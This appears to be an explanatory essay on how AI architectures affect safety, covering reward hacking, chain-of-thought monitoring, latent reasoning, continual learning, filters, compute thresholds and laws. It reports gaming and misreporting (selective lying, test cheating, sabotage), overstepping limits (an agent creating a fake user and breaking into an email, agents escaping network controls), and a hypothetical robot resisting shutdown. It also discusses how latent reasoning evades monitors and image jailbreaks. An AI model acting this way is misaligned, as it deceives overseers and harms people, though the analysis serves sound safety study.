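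An obvious shortcut is to train a second network to recognise good and bad behaviour and use its output as the agent's reward. Suppose this network detects nine lies in ten. An agent that lies only when it can tell that the lie will go undetected avoids every penalty, as an honest agent does, and also gains whatever the lies bring. A reward based on visible behaviour therefore favours the agent that lies selectively. Byrnes describes this as "it's bad to lie" becoming "it's bad to get caught lying".

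### Imitation inside a new design

A successor to the language model could build on existing models and methods. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Foom & Doom 2* that if a MuZero-like approach returns, developers will probably use language models as a component of it. He also expects worse versions to come before full AGI, and thinks methods such as training on human feedback would carry over.

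Robotics gives some support to this forecast. RT-2 handled unfamiliar situations far better when it started from web-trained weights than when it learned from robot data alone. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep training models to imitate web data, whether or not this makes them safer.

Byrnes doubts that the human influence would last. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To progress as human civilisation has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, so they would have to keep ideas that helped to achieve something. After centuries of such selection, he thinks, little of the original human text would still matter.

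A reader replied that people in the box would also select ideas by their results, but their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. If a model imitated people well enough, it might imitate their restraint as well as their way of inventing things. Byrnes thinks language models cannot imitate long-term learning at all, as he argued about Joe and category theory. Nobody has run an experiment that resembles the box, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition.

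Deliberately keeping an AI close to human behaviour may also make it less capable. In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk announcement, Cohen (2026) argues that an agent trained to maximise long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward, which means stopping people from interfering. Remedies include making the agent imitate humans, assume the worst about what it doesn't know (pessimism) or ignore distant rewards (myopia). Cohen thinks all of these unavoidably make a system less capable, so a company that adopts them could lose to one that doesn't. He concludes that countries would need to coordinate.

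### Language models that train for a high score

Paul Christiano's warning about an AI takeover does not depend on a new architecture. Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, lectured on AI risk in Toronto in November 2026, soon after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can't stop them, just as an ordinary citizen can't stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

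According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano's reason is that training rewards a high score rather than teaching an AI to help people, and models are learning to game the scoring. His example came from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude, in which it took unauthorised actions on the real internet. The agent had posted malicious code, and a maintainer of the software was obstructing it. By Christiano's account, the agent created a false user to argue that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

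Byrnes thinks reward has less influence in today's models. He estimates that about 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. A network with random weights would have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human or AI feedback to 1%, and training on checkable tasks to 30%. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement.

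*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports him. A short period of reward training mostly taught a model to put its answers in the required format. After 2,000 further steps, its accuracy regardless of format rose modestly, from 30% to 40.8%. Most of this improvement came from making the model more likely to give successful answers that it could already produce occasionally.

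This is less reassuring about a model's character than about its competence. In Byrnes's example, reward training makes the proof 300 times more likely. Raising the rate at which a model lies from 1% to 90% requires only a 90-fold change. Reward training that is too weak to create new abilities can therefore still make a model dishonest.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a formula that shows when this would happen. They treat each way of answering, r, as a path with a fixed chance of success g(r). Training maximises success minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The best possible result is

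$$p_{\text{new}}(r)=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of programming tasks before training, and honest work passes the tests half the time. The table gives its cheating rate afterwards.

| How often cheating passes the tests | Strong penalty (β = 0.5) | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
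|---|---|---|
| Never | 4% | 0.07% |
| As often as honest work | 10% | 10% |
| Always | 23% | 94% |

Cho and colleagues proved that the middle row holds in general. If safety and success are independent, training leaves safety unchanged. They then tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights that had received reward training in mathematics or programming. On 1,418 harmful prompts, including requests for hate speech and dangerous physical advice, reward training maintained or improved the models' safety. The formula predicts this, because writing hate speech doesn't help a model solve equations. The prompts didn't test whether a model would cheat at the tasks it had been trained on, where safety and success can conflict.

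*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed OpenAI's o3-mini through reinforcement learning. A version that learned to exploit flaws in its reward became more deceptive about its tool use during training, while a comparison version became less deceptive.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found a wider effect. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, and it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. So the harm seems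 to depend partly on how the model interprets its cheating, which a formula about success rates leaves out.

Reward training doesn't always make models more inclined to seek power. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly published language model, the same 76 tasks at 16 stages of its training. The tasks covered topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed that kind of reasoning.

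| Stage of training | Tasks with such reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise came before reward training started, and the further rise to step 200 was only six tasks. The later fall is larger, and a version with 32 billion weights also ended lower, falling from 35.5% to 22.4%. However, a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens. Reward training often makes a model's reasoning longer, so some of the later answers may have been cut off before reaching a plan.

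These experiments are evidence against the idea that reward automatically corrupts a language model. The clearest damage appeared where models were rewarded for cheating. Developers can reduce that damage by fixing flaws in their tests, but only if they find them, which gets harder as tasks become longer and more difficult to check. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

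### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun draws the opposite conclusion about planners. In lectures since 2023 he has called his six-module design "objective-driven AI". Engineers write the objectives that govern its every action, including guardrails such as a limit on how fast a robot arm may move near a person. He argues that this makes the design easier to control than a language model, because fine-tuning a language model makes bad answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

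Byrnes replied in an essay that LeCun's plan "has an unsolved technical alignment problem". Engineers can choose what to put in the cost module, but they still don't know what that should be. One suggestion in LeCun's 2022 paper is to give the machine empathy by rewarding it for perceiving joy in nearby people. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes how a planner with a similar objective, maximising the chance that a person is happy, may drug that person by force.

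Suppose a household robot measures how joyful its owner looks each hour, as a score J from 0 to 1, and the penalty for that hour is 1 − J. The robot plans ten hours ahead.

| Plan | Apparent joy per hour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cook dinner and talk | 0.6 | 4 |
| Say, falsely, that a sick friend has recovered | 0.8 | 2 |
| Put a euphoric drug in the owner's tea | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Let the owner switch it off at once | 0 | 10 |

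The robot chooses the drug, even though every module works as designed. It rates being switched off as the worst outcome because it would then perceive no more joy. An engineer can add a large penalty for giving anyone a drug, but then the plan that scores best is the lie. Penalizing lies requires detecting them, and the robot will favour the lies that its detector misses. A better world model makes the robot better at finding such plans. Making the objective permanent stops the robot from changing it, but also preserves the engineer's mistake.

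The critic, the part of LeCun's design that learns to predict future costs, is another weak point. The system relies on these predictions for anything beyond its planning horizon, and they can be wrong in situations unlike its past experience. It can normally correct them afterwards, but Byrnes points out that this is too late if the system has already done something irreversible, such as sending out a copy of itself.

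LeCun could answer that engineers would discover the tea problem in a simulator or a weak robot, long before it mattered. He relies on this kind of gradual engineering in his public remarks. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report, quotes him as calling an AI takeover science fiction. He said that AI develops step by step in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot appear suddenly, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jets. RoboJEPA's steady improvement fits this account better than it fits Byrnes's sudden leap. But gradual progress helps only if faults show up during testing, and a robot that understood the test could behave well until it ended.

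In an October 2026 interview with Fortune, LeCun also dismissed that year's incidents with runaway agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". His criticism of the test environments is fair for Anthropic's incidents, in which a mistake had left internet access open. It fits OpenAI's less well, since those models used an unknown flaw to get past the controls. And an agent that does exactly what somebody asked, at the expense of everybody else, is the kind of machine that Byrnes fears. Better test environments would have prevented some of the damage without changing what the agents were willing to do.

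### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, proposes removing the goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would use them to estimate probabilities. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

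A Scientist AI could help human researchers, or it could check the actions of an ordinary agent. To judge an action a, given data D, it would average over the theories T instead of trusting the most likely one:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,T)$$

Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was in a simulation before it published a malicious package on the real internet. Suppose a Scientist AI had estimated a 90% chance that it was a simulation, where the package would do no harm, and a 95% chance of harm if the internet was real. The overall chance of harm would be 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. With a limit of 1%, the Scientist AI would have blocked the action even though it thought the internet was probably fake.

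The main objection is that a good enough question-answerer is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody can ask it which action is most likely to make a company money, take that action and ask again. Leo Gao proposed much the same loop for GPT-3 in 2020, and the software for it is now free. The operators of a Scientist AI could refuse such questions, but safety would then depend on their refusal and on nobody copying the system.

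Science requires decisions about which experiments to run and which ideas to pursue, and Byrnes argues with his sealed box that such choices have to be guided by their results. If he is right, a Scientist AI would either need something like goals or have to leave those decisions to people, and so be slower than an agent that decides for itself. Companies would then have a reason to prefer the agent, as Cohen expects with other safety measures that reduce capability. A Scientist AI that only checked somebody else's agent would avoid part of this problem, because it would only have to predict harm, but it would still need to understand the agent's plans well enough to tell what they would lead to.

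## Which safeguards and laws depend on the architecture

AI companies already use a cruder version of the checker Bengio proposes, in which one model reads another's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and flags anything suspicious. This works because today's models do much of their harder reasoning in words. Other safeguards rely on other features of today's models, such as weights that stay fixed after release or the high cost of training.

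### Why hard thinking appears in text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why a transformer has to write things down during long tasks. As the parity problem showed, a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row in one run. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token, which the next run reads at its first layer. If a model has 60 layers and a task needs 1,000 steps in a row, some intermediate results have to pass through the text.

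Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms, such as an AI copying itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, would need reasoning this long. Models also often write out reasoning they could do silently, which helps monitors today, but a model could stop doing this.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and outputs than when they read its reasoning. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

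However, the reasoning a model needs to write down for a task doesn't have to be incriminating. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* compares a model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use the notebook for train times while keeping the plot out of it.

Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could make chains of thought less useful:

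1. Heavier reinforcement learning may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, because the reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Developers may train the reasoning itself, for example to be shorter or less offensive, so that it no longer reflects how the model reaches its decisions.
3. Training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too, since the same weights produce both.
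4. New architectures may carry long reasoning in internal numbers.

Only the fourth requires a change of architecture.

### Coconut

The best-known example of such latent reasoning is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary language model picks a token x and takes that token's own list of numbers, e(x), as its next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the list from the network's last layer, h, straight back in:

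$$\text{ordinary: }E_{t+1}=e(x_{t+1})\qquad\qquad\text{Coconut: }E_{t+1}=h_t$$

Here E is the input to the next run. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 can carry at most about 16 bits. In the smallest GPT-2, h contains 768 numbers, which could carry over 12,000 bits if each number takes 16 bits. This upper limit is nearly 800 times that of a token, though a model may use only a fraction of it.

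Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with a latent one and retrained the model, then did the same with the first two steps, and so on. They penalised errors only in the remaining text, so nothing forced a latent step to resemble the words it had replaced.

The researchers tested Coconut mainly on a logic puzzle that required finding a route through a web of statements about which categories belong to which. A version of GPT-2 that reasoned in words often invented links or headed for the wrong target. Coconut became more accurate as it used more latent steps. When the researchers switched it back to words partway through, they found that one latent step could keep several possible next moves open, whereas a written step selects one.

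People can partly read latent reasoning, at least in a small model solving a puzzle with a known set of moves. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on models of up to four billion weights, which is still far smaller than commercial models. Coconut is also awkward to train because each latent step has to wait for the previous one.

### Measuring hidden depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring the longest computation a system can do without a readable step in between. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, then set a standard for what counts as readable, so that a developer could report the figure before training begins. The online version from Redwood Research, the safety organisation where they work, gives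 an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

$$D\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\right)$$

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and n is the number of tokens in the context. The table applies this to an invented model with L = 60, d = 8,192 and n = 131,072.

| Change to the model | Hidden depth |
|---|---|
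| None | 5,160 |
| Context twice as long | 5,220 |
| Lists twice as long | 5,400 |
| Every layer used twice before each token | 10,320 |
| 100 Coconut steps in a row | 516,000 |

Ordinary model growth barely changes this depth. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, and 100 latent steps would take even this mid-sized model far above that.

### Astra

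In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth", which sends text through the same layers more than once before writing a token. This technique, listed in the fourth row of the table, is a much milder change than Coconut. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) points out that Pachocki did not deny the recurrence, but adds that a model of this depth must still write down much of its reasoning. In Fortune's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, several experts told Kahn (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

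Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessors. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes test results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One test measures how well a model can control the form or content of its reasoning when told to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

The UK's AI Security Institute also estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about half an hour without writing out any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had estimated about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and projected about seven by 2028. The gap is large, although the two estimates come from different tests and Astra may have seen some of the questions in training.

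OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline to greater general ability and say the architecture had little effect. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth could be a significant part of it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, but so does getting better at predicting text. The team expects models to become harder to monitor as their intelligence grows. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking text prediction to reasoning without text and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures.

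Latent reasoning on Coconut's scale could therefore destroy this safeguard quickly, but developers may lose it even if they keep the present architecture. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki described the company's ability to rely on it as "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's Tomek Korbak says that, for now, monitors that see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still work reliably.

Developers have made modest promises. In March 2026 Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated OpenAI's commitment not to train the reasoning of its frontier models directly, and said the company would report how well models control their reasoning. In the Astra system card, OpenAI adds that it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't specify the limit. Neither promise rules out latent reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of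 Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish monitorability tests and, "all else equal", avoid training the reasoning to look nice. Some OpenAI staff have called for a joint commitment by several companies.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Testing a model before release is informative because every copy has the same weights as the one tested. If the model has no serious failures in 3,000 varied tasks, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below about 0.1%.

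The result says less about a system that goes on learning. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would produce about 1,750 versions in a year. If each update has a chance q of introducing a serious fault that automatic tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in k updates is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If q is one in 1,000, this comes to 83% over a year. Outside testers could not examine every version closely. The AI Security Institute did not manage to complete its agent tests of monitorability even on Astra, a single model. If each customer's copy learned separately, testers would have no common version to examine.

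In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training even on harmless examples could make GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Language-model agents that save notes already have a milder form of this problem. The notes change how the agents behave, but a person can read and delete them, which is much harder to do with a change spread across billions of weights.

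Continual learning particularly undermines the argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability, since the model could later learn it. METR relied mainly on this kind of argument when it accepted Anthropic's "low" risk rating. For a system that keeps learning, the argument would be valid only for a set period, and developers would need to retest the system at intervals and keep an earlier version ready to restore.

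### Filters for pictures and sound

Companies also screen what users send and what models produce. Most of these filters were first built for text, and each new kind of input gives an attacker another way to get past them. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the automated attacks of the time were unreliable against text models, but that altered images easily made multimodal models misbehave. An attacker can change an image by amounts too small for a person to notice, which allows far more variations than choosing from a fixed list of tokens. Other studies found that models sometimes obeyed a request in a picture or recording that they would have refused in writing.

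Those early success rates don't apply to the products of late 2026. A developer can also transcribe speech and extract the words in an image before filtering them, although this misses alterations that aren't words. Robots' input is harder to filter because it includes whatever is in front of the camera, such as a sign that somebody has put up. Their output is also harder to screen, because a text filter that recognises instructions for a poison can't predict whether RT-2's output "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255" will knock over a kettle. To do that, the filter would need the kettle's position and its own world model to predict the movement.

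### Counting operations

Training an ordinary transformer takes roughly six operations per weight per token. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion tokens, needs about 10²⁶ operations. If 20,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes almost five months. Few organisations can afford this, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide, so governments can use training computation as a rough early sign of a powerful model.

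Training compute is not a reliable sign of danger if a dangerous system needs much less of it, as Steven Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI. At 10²⁴ operations, the rough figure for a human brain, a training run of the same length would need only 200 chips, which many universities could afford. A compute limit low enough to cover that run would also cover many harmless models.

### Three laws and four systems

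The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the working test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate either language, as text or audio, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

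California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law doesn't mention any particular kind of output. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10²⁶ threshold, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

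The table applies these definitions to four invented systems. It assumes that a large company sells each of them in all three places.

| System | Training operations | EU rules for general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered, with systemic risk presumed | Covered |
| Robot model that produces only movements | 2 × 10²⁶ | Fails the working test | Probably covered |
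| Robot model that also writes text, like RT-2 | 10²⁴ | Probably covered, with no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered |
| Small agent trained by reward | 10²¹ | Fails the working test | Not covered |

The Commission could still correct both failures under EU rules. The guidelines allow exceptions, so it could treat an unusually general model as general-purpose, and it can designate such a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than computation. A small brain-like AGI would presumably qualify, but only after someone had recognized how general it was. The American laws have no similar exception for a model below the threshold, though California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

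SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends little on architecture. It includes mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage caused by an AI that escapes its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the definition covers only frontier models, so the law would not apply to a small agent that did the same.

In Europe, the definition also determines who has to report on whether a model's reasoning is readable. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, developers file monitorability reports with the Commission's AI Office under the EU's code of practice. The developer of a planner that produced only movements could have no report to file, even if the planner were far less readable than Astra.

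Laws on hacking and product safety apply regardless of a machine's design, as do the parts of the AI Act that regulate uses such as hiring. Enforcing these laws still requires evidence of what happened. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly assumes that the present approach to AI will continue. It covers only foundation models (large, broadly trained networks) that gain their abilities through gradient descent. It addresses AI as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

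Their reasons are mostly practical. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They also see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI built under the current paradigm from exceeding human level.

The plan also assumes that abilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Gradual progress would let researchers test each safeguard on a slightly more capable system than the last. Shah and colleagues accept that a single leap from chatbots to an AI that could replace all human work would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen. Byrnes predicts something close to such a leap. LeCun's world models fit the plan better, since they also learn by gradient descent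 and have so far improved gradually.

The plan's second line of defence depends less on architecture. It treats the AI as an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The table sorts this and the other safeguards by how well they would work under three possible changes.

| Safeguard | Long latent reasoning | Learning after release | A small training run |
|---|---|---|---|
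| Reading the model's reasoning | Fails | Works while the reasoning stays in text | Works if the system reasons in text |
| One round of tests before release | Works, but gives less insight into motives | Fails over time | Works if somebody runs it |
| Filters on text inputs and outputs | Work | Need regular retesting | Work if the system uses text |
| Thresholds for training computation | Work | Weaken if much of the learning comes later | Fail |
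| Isolation, limited permissions and monitoring of actions | Work | Work, but need updating | Work if the operator uses them |
| Repairing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA | Work | Work | Work |

The safeguards in the last two rows hold up best across architectures because they restrict what a system can do in the world, however it works. They can still fail, as they did when OpenAI's models got past their network controls in July 2026, and a more capable system would presumably be harder to contain. Isolation also requires the operator to choose it, and the developers of a small system below every threshold might have no specific legal duty to isolate it.
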